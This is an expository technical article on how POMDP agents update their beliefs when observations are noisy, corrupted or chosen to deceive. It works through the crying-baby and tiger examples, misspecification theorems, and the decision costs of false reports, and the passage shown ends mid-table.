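# Belief updating in POMDP agents when observations are false or deceptive

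## Beliefs, observations and the update rule

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that chooses a series of actions without seeing the state of the world. Instead, the agent receives observations that depend probabilistically on the hidden state, so any one of them may suggest the wrong state. Karl Johan Åström introduced the model in 1965, and Smallwood and Sondik developed early algorithms for it. *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists robot navigation, medical treatment planning and spoken dialogue among its uses.

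A POMDP agent keeps a probability for every state, and this distribution is its belief. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which made POMDPs central to artificial intelligence, opens with the example of a robot in an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it moves, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. After a while, it might be nearly certain that it is in the northeast corner of a floor but have little idea whether the floor is the fourth or the seventh. A single best guess would leave out this uncertainty, which the robot can use to decide to go and read a sign.

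A POMDP agent uses Bayes' rule to revise its belief after each observation. The update depends partly on the agent's own model of how observations arise, so the revised belief can be wrong when they arise in some other way.

### The model and the update

The textbook chapter *Beliefs* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022) illustrates each of the seven parts of a POMDP with the crying-baby problem.

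- S, the states: the baby is hungry or sated.
- A, the actions: feed the baby, ignore it, or sing to it, which brings out a clearer signal.
- T(s′ | s, a), the transition model, is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A sated baby becomes hungry with probability 0.1 if ignored, a hungry baby stays hungry until someone feeds it, and feeding always works.
- R(s, a), the rewards: −10 whenever the baby is hungry, and a further −5 for the effort of feeding.
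- Ω, the observations: crying or quiet.
- O(o | s′, a), the observation model, is the probability of observation o once action a has led to state s′. For an ignored baby, it is 0.8 for crying if the baby is hungry and 0.1 if it is sated.
- γ, the discount, here 0.9, which shrinks the weight of each later reward. Maximising a discounted sum comes to the same thing as maximising an ordinary sum when the process has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step.

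Write b(s) for the agent's current probability of state s. After an action a and an observation o, the update has two steps. The agent first predicts, pushing its belief through the transition model:

p(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Then it reweights each predicted probability by the likelihood of what it observed:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) p(s′) / Pr(o | b, a)

The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It is also the probability the agent gave, just before looking, to the observation it then received.

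Suppose a parent starts at even odds and ignores the baby. The predicted probabilities are 0.55 for hungry (0.5 plus a tenth of 0.5) and 0.45 for sated. The baby then cries. Reweighting gives 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 for hungry and 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 for sated. These sum to 0.485, the predicted probability of crying, and dividing 0.44 by that sum gives a probability of 0.907 that the baby is hungry. If the baby had been quiet, the same calculation would have given 0.214.

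An observation can raise a small probability but not a probability of zero, because reweighting only multiplies. Just after a feed, the prediction step sets the probability of hungry to exactly 0. If the bottle was in fact empty, the parent's belief is wrong and no cry can correct it in that step. If an observation has probability zero in every state that the agent still considers possible, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the updated belief is undefined. The code that Kochenderfer and colleagues print resets the belief to uniform in that case, a programming choice that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

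With continuous states, linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, the same two steps become the Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking position.

### Log-odds

With two states there is a more convenient way to write the update. Divide the formula for one state by the formula for the other. The denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves a sum:

log [b′(s₁) / b′(s₂)] = log [p(s₁) / p(s₂)] + log [O(o | s₁, a) / O(o | s₂, a)]

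The left side is the new log-odds. The last term depends on the observation and the model, not on what the agent believed beforehand. In natural logarithms, a cry adds log 8, about 2.08, to the log-odds of hungry, and quiet subtracts about 1.50. If the hidden state never changes, the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged, and the log-odds are the starting log-odds plus a running total of these terms. The tiger problem, where an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger, is an example.

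The running total makes it easy to see how much a false item changes the result. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* guide gives an example with three pieces of evidence about whether someone called Betty is picking you up, worth −1, +2 and +1 bits (base-2 logarithms). They total +2 bits, which moves even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If somebody invented the two-bit item, the answer should have been 50% regardless of the order in which the items came, because the other two cancel.

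### Why the belief can stand in for the history

In the most general definition, an agent's policy assigns an action to every possible history of actions and observations. With three actions and two observations, there are over 60 million such histories after ten steps, whereas the belief about the baby is a single number.

If the model is right, the belief is a sufficient statistic for the agent's history. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that, given a "properly computed" current belief, no further data about past actions or observations would tell the agent anything more about the current state. A policy can therefore map beliefs to actions, and planning becomes a fully observed decision problem whose states are beliefs.

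The belief is an adequate summary of the history only if the model used to compute it is correct. Suppose the state is fixed and a sensor errs equally often in both directions. After fifty reports each way, the belief is back where it started, and an agent that stores only its belief can't distinguish this from having received no reports. If the sensor's accuracy in the model is 95%, an even split is overwhelming evidence that something is wrong with the model, but an agent that kept only the belief no longer has that evidence.

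The planner also uses the belief to value actions, averaging each action's reward over the states, weighted by their probability. Ignoring the baby for one step is therefore worth −9.07 when the agent's probability that the baby is hungry is 0.907, and −2.14 when it is 0.214. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, since the agent seems to earn reward "for merely believing that it is in good states". They defend it on the grounds that the belief comes from a correct model and so equals the true probability of being in each state. This defence fails if the model is incorrect, and an agent that wrongly heard quiet will value ignoring the baby at −2.14 even though the baby is probably hungry.

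### What Bayes' rule guarantees

When the model is right, beliefs match frequencies. If the parent's situation is repeated 2,000 times, the baby ends up hungry in 1,100 of the runs and cries in 880 of those; it is sated in 900 and cries in 90. Of the 970 runs with crying, 880 have a hungry baby, which is 90.7% and matches the agent's belief. The other 90 cries are misleading. A correct model guarantees that the agent is right in 90.7% of the cases where its belief is 90.7%, but it doesn't guarantee that each observation is truthful or each belief accurate.

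The conditions are strict. Fox's robotics lecture notes, *Bayesian Filtering*, list them as a static world, independent noise and a "perfect model, no approximation errors". Independence is easy to break without noticing. If two monitors relay the same cry and the parent treats them as separate evidence, the log-odds rise by 2.08 twice for one event. Kochenderfer and colleagues advise designers who don't know their models well to use more spread-out distributions, which keep any single observation from moving the belief very far. This limits overconfidence but doesn't restore the match between beliefs and frequencies.

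### Three things "false" can mean

The 90 cries from sated babies are *noise*. They are false observations because they point to the wrong state, but the observation model includes them at the right rate, so the belief of 0.907 already accounts for them.

*Corruption* is falsehood that the observation model leaves out. Suppose the baby monitor develops a fault and turns half of all silences into cries. Under the actual observation process, a cry now occurs 90% of the time when the baby is hungry and 55% of the time when it is sated. In the 2,000 runs, 990 cries come from hungry babies and 495 from sated ones, so the baby is hungry in two-thirds of the runs with a cry. After a cry, a *naive agent*, which keeps updating with its original observation model, still assigns hunger a probability of 0.907. An *informed agent*, which updates with the actual observation process, assigns it 0.667. The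 informed agent doesn't know which cries the fault produced, but knowing how often it produces them is enough to bring the agent's beliefs back in line with the frequencies. The agent also learns as much from silence as before, since this fault never produces a false silence.

Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, make a similar distinction for controllers. In one of their settings, the controller updates its beliefs with the true model but follows a policy optimised for an approximate one. In the other, it also computes its beliefs with the approximate model, so the error affects both its beliefs and its policy. They call this second setting the implementable case. It seems more realistic, because a designer who had the true model would be unlikely to plan with a different one.

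*Deception* occurs when someone chooses the observations in order to mislead. *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP* (Zhang and Zhu, 2020) adopts a definition based on intentionally causing another to "acquire or continue to have a false belief". A POMDP agent is a natural target because it has an explicit belief. The paper also uses separate flags for whether an observation is wrong and whether anyone altered it. An altered observation can be true, for example when a noisy sensor errs and the tampering happens to flip its reading back.

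A deceiver may be able to mislead an agent without falsifying any observation, by choosing which true ones to show. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, discuss the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks door 1 of three, hoping for a car, and the host then opens door 3 to reveal a goat. If the contestant rules out door 3 and rescales the remaining probabilities, doors 1 and 2 get one half each. This is wrong because it ignores how the host decides what to show. Suppose the host must always reveal a goat behind an unpicked door, and chooses at random when both hide one. The host then opens door 3 half the time if the car is behind door 1 and every time if it is behind door 2, so Bayes' rule gives door 1 a probability of one third and door 2 two thirds. If the host instead opens a door only when the contestant has picked the car, seeing the goat makes it certain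 that the car is behind door 1.

Grünwald and Halpern's remedy is to update on a larger space that includes the host's protocol, though they admit that it's often unclear what the probabilities in that space should be. With a faulty monitor, one could at least measure them, but a deceiver can change the protocol in response to the agent's beliefs, so there are no fixed likelihoods to measure. The security survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the extreme version, in which an adversary picks observations to push the agent's belief as far as possible from the true distribution over states.

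### How far apart two beliefs are

The simplest measure of the gap between two beliefs is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With two states, it is the difference in the probability of either one. Starting from the same prior, the parent's beliefs after hearing a cry and after hearing quiet differ by 0.907 − 0.214 = 0.69. The scale here runs from 0 to 1, but Demirci and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, so their figures are twice as large.

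The gap in probability depends heavily on the agent's prediction before the observation. If the predicted probability of hungry had been 0.99, a cry would have raised it to 0.999 and quiet would have lowered it to 0.957, a gap of only 0.04. In log-odds, the gap is 3.58 in both cases. A false observation can therefore barely change the probabilities of a nearly certain agent while shifting its log-odds as much as those of an agent in doubt.

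For the same reason, the distance between two beliefs can grow even without further false observations. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) notes that the Bayesian update can increase the total variation distance between two beliefs, which makes errors over long horizons hard to bound. Suppose one parent gives hungry a probability of 0.01 and another, misled earlier, gives it 0.10. After both hear the same genuine cry, and ignoring the prediction step, their probabilities become 0.07 and 0.47, so the distance between their beliefs grows from 0.09 to 0.40.

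The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over outcomes of P × log(P/Q), and it measures how poorly Q predicts data drawn from P. It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P. It isn't symmetric. For the beliefs after quiet and after a cry, it is 1.37 when P is the belief after quiet, and 1.11 when the two are swapped.

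*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) considers an agent that entertains only hypotheses A and B when the truth is C. With enough data, the agent becomes certain of whichever hypothesis has the smaller KL divergence from the truth. Jewson (2026), reviewing the general theory in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, adds that more data generally doesn't fix this, and that the uncertainty the agent reports stops matching its real error rate. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes the resulting harm as ranging from "non-existent to profound", and argues that one has to check the model from outside because updating within it won't reveal the fault.

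These results concern a fixed unknown, so suppose that the baby stays sated all night, that the parent knows only that its state won't change, and that the faulty monitor reports crying 55% of the time. The naive agent expects reports of crying 80% of the time if the baby is hungry and 10% if it is sated. The actual reports diverge less from the hungry hypothesis (0.16) than from the sated one (0.63), so the naive agent ends the night certain that the baby is hungry. An informed agent with the same monitor expects 90% if the baby is hungry and 55% if it is sated, so it becomes certain that the baby is sated, without finding out which cries were real.

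## One false report in the tiger problem, and then many

The baby's state can change between observations, which makes the effect of a single false observation hard to follow. In the tiger problem, the state stays fixed while the agent listens. The agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, and it can either listen or open a door. Each time it listens, it receives a report that gives the tiger's correct location with probability 0.85 and the wrong one with probability 0.15. The reward is −1 for listening, +10 for opening the safe door, and −100 for opening the tiger's door. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

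Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman presented the tiger problem in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* as a modified version of a classic problem. The tiger problem is still in use. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning by language models, has a test environment with the same 0.85 probability and the same rewards.

Each report moves the log-odds by ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, towards the door it points to. A "left" and a "right" cancel, so the belief depends only on how many more reports one side has than the other. From even odds, a lead of one gives a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on that side, a lead of two gives 0.97 and a lead of three gives 0.995. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the optimal policy depends only on this lead. An agent that starts with no information should listen until one side leads by two. If listening is only 65% accurate,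 each report moves the log-odds by just 0.62 and the required lead rises to five.

### Three ways to corrupt the reports

Zhang and Zhu place what they call a deceptive kernel between the world and the agent. The kernel takes in the original observation and puts out another, while the naive agent goes on updating as if reports were correct 85% of the time. They try three kernels on the tiger problem:

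- *Prob* suppresses some of the correct reports, so that only 60% of reports are correct.
- *Rand* ignores the original report and picks one at random, so 50% are correct.
- *Oppo* always gives the false report, so none are correct.

For Oppo to make every report false, its kernel must depend on where the tiger is. Inverting what the agent would have heard still leaves 15% of reports correct, because ordinary listening errs 15% of the time and inverting an erroneous report makes it correct. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Zhu's formal definition, in which the kernel is a function of the observation alone. If such a kernel flips the observation with probability f, reports are correct at a rate of 0.85 − 0.7f, which can't go below 0.15. A kernel that always outputs "left" would be wrong every time if the tiger is on the right, but correct every time if it is on the left.

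Zhang and Zhu also reduce the penalty for meeting the tiger to 20 and end the game when a door opens. Neither change affects how the agent updates its belief after a report.

### The belief gap after one report

Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the tiger's true position before it listens. After a correct report, Bayes' rule raises this to

0.85p / [0.85p + 0.15(1 − p)]

and after an incorrect one lowers it to

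0.15p / [0.15p + 0.85(1 − p)]

Zhang and Zhu compare the two beliefs by dividing the first by the second:

ratio = (0.85/0.15) × [0.15p + 0.85(1 − p)] / [0.85p + 0.15(1 − p)]

The fraction on the right falls steadily as p rises, from close to 0.85/0.15 when p is near 0 to close to 0.15/0.85 when p is near 1. The whole ratio therefore lies between (0.85/0.15)² = 32.1 and 1, so one false report can make a belief up to 32 times too small. Zhang and Zhu call this upper bound "outstanding", but the numbers for particular priors are less alarming.

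| Prior on the true position | After a correct report | After an incorrect report | Ratio | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.0018 | 30.4 | 0.05 | 3.47 |
| 0.10 | 0.386 | 0.019 | 20.1 | 0.37 | 3.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.850 | 0.150 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 3.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.981 | 0.614 | 1.6 | 0.37 | 3.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.946 | 1.06 | 0.05 | 3.47 |

The ratio gets near 32 only when the agent has already almost ruled out the truth. With a prior of 0.01 on the truth, the agent ends up at least 94% sure of the wrong door whichever report it hears. At the even prior the agent starts with, the ratio is 5.7.

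The ratio also depends on which door is measured. At a prior of 0.99, the probability of the *wrong* position is 0.0018 after a correct report and 0.054 after an incorrect one, a thirtyfold difference, while the ratio for the true position in the same row is 1.06. The product of these two ratios is the ratio of the odds, which is 32.1 at every prior. Receiving a false report rather than a correct one therefore changes the odds by this factor, and the probability of the truth by at most this factor. The logarithm of the factor, 2 ln(17/3) = 3.47, is the gap in the last column.

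The gap in probability behaves differently from both. It equals 0.7x / (0.1275 + 0.49x), where x = p(1 − p), and it increases with x. Since x is largest at p = 0.5, the gap is also largest there, at 0.70.

The gap in probability matters for the agent's next decision, because the agent weights rewards by probability. The gap in log-odds measures how much evidence it takes to correct the error. Whatever its prior, an agent that hears a false report instead of a correct one stays two correct reports behind as long as the tiger stays put, but the gap in probability shrinks as correct reports accumulate. Suppose two agents start at even odds, and one hears a correct report while the other hears a false one. Both then hear the same ten reports, eight of them correct. Their beliefs in the truth are now 0.999995 and 0.9998. Their log-odds still differ by 3.47, but their expected rewards are almost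 the same.

### Many reports

A single false report therefore does little lasting harm if the later reports are honest. If the corruption continues, the log-odds follow a random walk with steps of 1.73. Let q be the actual rate of correct reports. A step goes towards the truth with probability q and away from it with probability 1 − q, so the drift towards the truth is

q × 1.73 − (1 − q) × 1.73 = (2q − 1) × 1.73

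The table gives the drift for honest listening, Zhang and Zhu's three kernels, and inversion. The last column gives the probability that an agent starting with a 50/50 belief is at least 97% sure of the wrong door after 20 reports.

| Reports | q | Drift per report | Average log-odds of the truth after 20 reports | Chance of being at least 97% sure of the wrong door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
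| Honest | 0.85 | +1.21 | +24.3 | 0.00004 |
| Prob | 0.6 | +0.35 | +6.9 | 0.13 |
| Rand | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Inverted | 0.15 | −1.21 | −24.3 | 0.9998 |
| Oppo | 0 | −1.73 | −34.7 | 1 |

The average position of the walk grows in proportion to the number of reports, while its random spread grows only with the square root of that number, so any nonzero drift eventually outweighs the spread. With Prob, the naive agent ends up certain of the truth, and the chance in the last column drops to about 0.017 after 100 reports.

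The trouble with Prob comes earlier. The naive agent moves its log-odds by 1.73 for each report, but a report that is correct 60% of the time justifies a move of only ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so the agent in effect counts each report about four times. When one side leads by two reports, the agent is 97% sure but right only 69% of the time.

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) found the same pattern when Bayesian methods choose between two wrong models. In one example, a fair coin produces the data, and the only hypotheses are that heads come up 42% or 60% of the time. The 42% hypothesis is closer to the truth and ends up with the higher probability. But after 1,000 tosses, the 60% hypothesis has a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets. If one of the hypotheses were true and both started out equally probable, the false one would get that high in at most about 1% of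 datasets. The 60% hypothesis exceeds that limit from 36 tosses to 11,611.

Under Rand, the agent's belief does not drift toward either door on average. Zhang and Zhu expected random reports to trap the agent near even odds, where it would keep listening as contradictory reports cancelled out. They calculated the probability that neither door has yet gained a lead of two reports. After two reports, it is 0.255 with honest listening and 0.5 with random reports, and after four it is 0.065 and 0.25. Random reports therefore do delay the agent, but the probability that it is still stuck halves with every further pair. Once one door leads by two, the agent is 97% sure of its answer, although that answer is wrong half the time.

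If the agent goes on listening to random reports, it can become nearly certain of one door without good reason. Yang and Zhu call their version of this problem the fair-coin paradox. The coin is fair again, and the two hypotheses, 40% and 60% heads, are equally wrong. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27% of datasets, and after a million tosses in fewer than 1%. In the rest, the posterior strongly favours one hypothesis or the other, each about half the time, although the data favour neither. The tiger agent becomes this confident much faster because its two hypotheses are further apart. After 100 random reports, it is over 99% sure of one door in 76% of runs.

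With Oppo, the reports are deterministic, and after twenty of them the agent assigns the truth a probability below one in a thousand trillion. If the kernel then stops working, the agent needs a surplus of twenty correct reports over false ones to return to even odds. Honest listening gives an average surplus of 0.7 per report, so this takes about 29 reports.

### Where the belief ends up

As with the faulty baby monitor, the agent's belief about a fixed state concentrates on the state whose predicted distribution of observations is closest, in KL divergence, to the actual distribution. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves the general theorem.

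The reason is the drift. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives the argument for two states. Divide the log-odds by the number of reports, and the result is an average of log-likelihood ratios. By the law of large numbers this average approaches its expected value under the actual observation process, which is

D(actual ‖ wrong state) − D(actual ‖ true state)

where D is the KL divergence from the actual reports to the reports that the agent's model predicts in that state. For Prob, the two divergences are 0.530 and 0.183. The difference is 0.347, exactly the drift in the table. For Oppo they are 0.163 and 1.897, so the wrong door fits much better. Inverted reports have a divergence of zero from the wrong door, because they are just what honest listening would produce if the tiger were there.

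The simplest version of the theorem assumes finitely many states and reports drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. The minimum is over the states to which the agent's prior gives some probability, so an agent that has ruled out the best-fitting state settles on the best-fitting of the others. With a continuum of possibilities, the theorem needs further assumptions. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) assumes a compact set of parameters, a smooth prior that is positive everywhere, and common support, meaning that every parameter allows exactly the outcomes that can actually occur. Oppo violates common support because correct reports never arrive, although the agent's model allows for them. This causes no problem with two doors. A problem would arise if the agent received a report that its model treats as impossible, because the divergence would then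 be infinite.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models that a finite list of parameters can't describe. The posterior again concentrates near the points in the prior's support with the smallest divergence. In these models, a prior that puts some weight close to the best-fitting distribution isn't always enough. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where further assumptions are necessary.

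Berk's theorem doesn't specify how long beliefs take to converge. In an example from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a signal comes up two-thirds of the time, and the agent considers only the rates 4/5 and 1/2. The rate 4/5 has the smaller divergence from the true rate, so the log-odds drift towards it, but by an average of only 0.008 per observation. A typical observation moves the log-odds by more than 0.6 in one direction or the other, so the accumulated drift takes nearly 7,000 observations to become as large as the typical random variation.

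The theorem also doesn't determine which state the belief will favor when several fit equally well. Berk showed that the belief need not converge in such cases. One example is the tiger agent with random reports, where both doors have a divergence of 0.337. The agent's log-odds follow a random walk without drift, which returns to its starting point infinitely often. The agent therefore keeps becoming nearly certain of one door, losing that certainty, and becoming nearly certain again, perhaps of the other door, though it spends a smaller and smaller share of its time in doubt.

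When there is a continuum of parameters, a tie between explanations that fit equally well can break. Jin's example is a worker with an unsuccessful career, who can explain it by a lack of ability or by ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel. Both explanations fit perfectly. Jin proves that the worker comes to believe the first, because it requires only one coincidence and so more of the parameters near it fit almost as well. The tiger agent's tie can't break this way because the tiger is behind one of only two doors, and there are no neighbouring parameters.

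All this assumes that the agent's actions don't affect what kind of data it gets. The assumption holds here as long as the agent only listens, because listening is a single action that always draws on the same source. When actions do affect the data, a misspecified agent may switch between them forever because the data from each action make another one look better, as Jin notes and Nyarko showed in 1991.

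### Certainty without a miscalculation

An agent can do every calculation correctly and still become sure of something false. Suppose the reports are random, and 53 out of 100 point left and 47 right. With left ahead by six, the agent's odds that the tiger is on the left are about 33,000 to 1. Yet if the tiger were on the left, the agent should have heard about 85 reports from that side, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so the count of 53 is nine standard deviations too low. If the tiger were on the right, the agent should have heard about 15 reports from the left, so the count is more than ten standard deviations too high.

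Both explanations fit the reports very badly, but Bayes' rule compares them only with each other. Dividing by the total probability of the reports cancels whatever the two explanations have in common, including how badly they both fit. The probabilities of "left" and "right" must then add up to 1, which leaves none for the possibility that the reports are unreliable. Because "right" fits slightly worse than "left", the agent becomes nearly certain of "left" over 100 reports.

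*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* analyzes a stream of identical signals, like the one Oppo produces. The agent grows more certain of the state the signals point to, even as the whole sequence becomes less likely under its model. For the tiger agent, a run of 50 identical reports has a probability of only 0.0003, even if the tiger is behind the door they point to. The agent also becomes more confident that 15% of future reports will point the other way, though none has yet. The text attributes this to the agent's "dogmatic view" of how signals arise. Inverted reports wouldn't even look improbable to the agent, because they have the frequencies it expects when the tiger is behind the other door.

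Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a practical version of this problem. Biologists use Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees from genetic sequences, and these methods give a probability of 100% so often that biologists now commonly report only probabilities below 100%. Some of these probabilities must be too high, because the same data can give near-certain support to conflicting trees under different models of how sequences evolve. Yang and Zhu suggest that the behaviour in their coin example may be a major cause. The candidate models are all wrong, some about equally wrong, and large datasets push the posterior to an extreme.

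An agent can go wrong in this way even if it knows that its source is unreliable. An exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* describes a biased news source that gets a signal, a or b, about which of two states, A or B, is true. The signal is a three-quarters of the time in state A and one-quarter of the time in state B. The source always reports a signals correctly, but it sometimes reports a when it has seen b. A reader is certain that the source falsifies half of its b signals, and so expects reports of a at a rate of 7/8 in state A and 5/8 in state B. Suppose the truth is B. Comparing the divergences shows that the reader ends up certain of A if more than 76.6% of reports are a, which happens when the source falsifies more than about 69% of its b signals. Every b report is genuine, but the reader expects half of the b signals to be reported, so it takes the shortage of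 b reports as evidence for A.

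## From a false belief to the wrong door

A wrong belief reduces the tiger agent's reward only if it changes what the agent does, either by making it listen longer than it needed to or by leading it to open the tiger's door. To calculate the loss, we can use Zhang and Zhu's one-door version of the game and ignore discounting. The rewards are −1 for listening, +10 for opening the safe door and −20 for opening the tiger's.

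### How a belief selects an action

Let p be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, which is a straight line in p. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the same is true of any plan, however long. They represent a plan as a tree, with a first action at the top and a branch for each observation that might follow. If the plan is worth V(s) when the true state is s, an agent with belief b values it at

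Σₛ b(s) V(s)

The list of values V(s), one for each state, is the plan's α-vector. The agent follows whichever plan has the highest value at its current belief. Each plan's value plotted against belief is a straight line, so the best value the agent can expect is the upper edge of these lines. Here are four plans for the tiger problem, with values that assume 85% of reports are correct.

| Plan | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if it is on the right | Value at belief p |
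| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the right door | +10 | −20 | 30p − 20 |
| Open the left door | −20 | +10 | 10 − 30p |
| Listen once, then trust the report | +4.5 | +4.5 | 4.5 |
| Listen until one side leads by two, then trust the lead | +6.41 | +6.41 | 6.41 |

Listening once is never the best of these, because waiting for a lead of two is worth more at every belief. Planning algorithms delete such dominated vectors to save work, as the survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) illustrates with the tiger problem. Even so, the number of vectors grows quickly. *POMDPy*, a software library by Emami, Hamlet and Crane (2015), needed 77 vectors to plan eight steps ahead in the tiger problem, although Emami judged by eye that three well-placed ones would come close. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) explains that when a problem has no fixed end, a set of vectors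 can still approximate the optimal value as closely as one likes.

The best plan changes where two lines cross. The line for opening the right door rises above the line for the last plan in the table at p = 0.88, but that plan starts counting from zero even if the agent already has a lead. If the agent can also choose plans that use its existing lead, it should open a door only if p is above 0.933 or below 0.067. An agent that starts from even odds first passes one of these thresholds when its lead reaches two.

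These thresholds depend on the payoffs and on how much time is left. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the penalty is 100 and the game restarts after a door opens. With one step left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure. With two steps left, it should listen whatever it believes, because opening a door would move the tiger and the agent would not know where it was for the final step. A false belief at that point does not change the agent's current action.

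### The cost of one false report

Suppose the agent receives a single report, either correct or false, and all later reports come from honest listening. The table shows what the agent does next and its average return from then on, using the same priors as the earlier belief gap calculation.

| Prior on the true position | After a correct report | After a false report | Cost of the false report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
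| 0.01 | Opens the tiger's door, −20 | Opens the tiger's door, −20 | 0 |
| 0.10 | Listens, +6.41 | Opens the tiger's door, −20 | 26.41 |
| 0.50 | Listens, +8.46 | Listens, +1.45 | 7.01 |
| 0.90 | Opens the safe door, +10 | Listens, +6.41 | 3.59 |
| 0.99 | Opens the safe door, +10 | Opens the safe door, +10 | 0 |

With a prior of 0.01 or 0.99, the agent wouldn't have chosen to listen, and a report it received anyway wouldn't change its action, because its belief would stay beyond the same threshold. An inaccurate belief does no harm in a state where the chosen action is already the best one, a fact that *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) uses in a proof about agents that choose which sensors to attend to.

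The gap in probability between the two beliefs is 0.37 at both 0.10 and 0.90, but the loss is seven times as large at 0.10. At 0.10, the false report moves the agent's belief past a threshold, and the agent takes an action it can't undo. At 0.90, the false report keeps the agent from opening the safe door immediately, but later honest reports usually lead it to open that door.

An agent at even odds does not open a door after a single report, whether the report is correct or false. But a false report leaves it one report from the threshold for opening the tiger's door and three from the threshold for opening the correct door. The agent then goes on to open the tiger's door 17.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% after a correct report, and listens another 3.3 times on average rather than 1.4.

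The harm a false observation does also depends on which way it is wrong. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, simulate a rover that can take a short corridor, which may contain impassable sand, or a longer route that is always safe. When false readings make good sand look impassable, the rover takes the long route more often but still reaches its target, whereas it gets stuck when they make impassable sand look good.

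### The same rule with corrupted reports

Now suppose that the corruption continues, and that a naive agent keeps to its rule of opening a door once one side leads by two. Group the reports into pairs. If a fraction q of reports are correct, a pair gives the truth a lead of two with probability q² and gives the wrong side that lead with probability (1 − q)². Otherwise the two reports cancel and the agent starts again. The probability of choosing the safe door is therefore

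P = q² / [q² + (1 − q)²]

and the average number of listens is

L = 2 / [q² + (1 − q)²]

The average return is 30P − 20 − L.

| Reports | q | Chooses the safe door | Average listens | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.85 | 97% | 2.7 | +6.41 |
| Prob | 0.6 | 69% | 3.8 | −3.08 |
| Rand | 0.5 | 50% | 4.0 | −9.00 |
| Inverted | 0.15 | 3% | 2.7 | −21.78 |
| Oppo | 0 | 0% | 2.0 | −22.00 |

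The agent's belief is 0.97 when it opens a door, in every row. It expects opening to be worth +9.1 on average, but the actual average is +0.8 under Prob, −5 under Rand and −20 under Oppo. The agent also gets little warning from how long it takes to decide, since it reaches its threshold sooner with Oppo than with honest reports.

*Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* gives an extreme example of this difference between expected and actual loss. The agent has a single sensor that always returns nothing, so a mistaken initial belief never changes. The paper's guarantee limits the expected loss under that initial belief, but the actual loss is the largest the problem allows.

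Waiting for a bigger lead helps only if reports are right more often than wrong. With q = 0.6, an agent that waits for a lead of five chooses the safe door 88% of the time, up from 69% with a lead of two. With q = 0.4, waiting for the larger lead cuts its success rate from 31% to 12%. The agent's rule is an example of the sequential probability ratio test, Abraham Wald's method for deciding between two hypotheses while collecting as little data as possible. *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2021) proves more generally that when a test uses the wrong probabilities and the drift points the wrong way, the probability of an error approaches one as the thresholds move further out.

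If the reports are random, waiting longer doesn't change the success rate at all. An agent that waits for a lead of five then needs 25 reports on average, compared with about 7 if the reports are honest. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) describes the same problem in sequential tests generally. These tests usually stop early, but if the model is wrong enough, they can need more data on average than a test with a fixed sample size.

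### Missing information and model error

Part of the naive agent's loss would remain even if it knew exactly how the reports had been corrupted, because worse reports carry less information. We can separate this part from the rest by comparing the naive agent with an informed agent that knows q and chooses the best rule for it.

- Under Prob, the informed agent opens a door after one report and averages −3.00.
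- Under Rand, it opens a door at once, since listening tells it nothing, and averages −5.
- With inverted reports, it waits for a lead of two and does the opposite of what the lead suggests. It averages +6.41, just as it would with honest reports.
- Under Oppo, it listens once, does the opposite, and gets +9 every time.

The informed agent's return is lower than the honest return because information is missing, and the naive agent's return is lower still because that agent also uses the wrong model.

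| Reports | Informed return | Naive return | Loss from missing information | Loss from the wrong model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prob | −3.00 | −3.08 | 9.41 | 0.08 |
| Rand | −5.00 | −9.00 | 11.41 | 4.00 |
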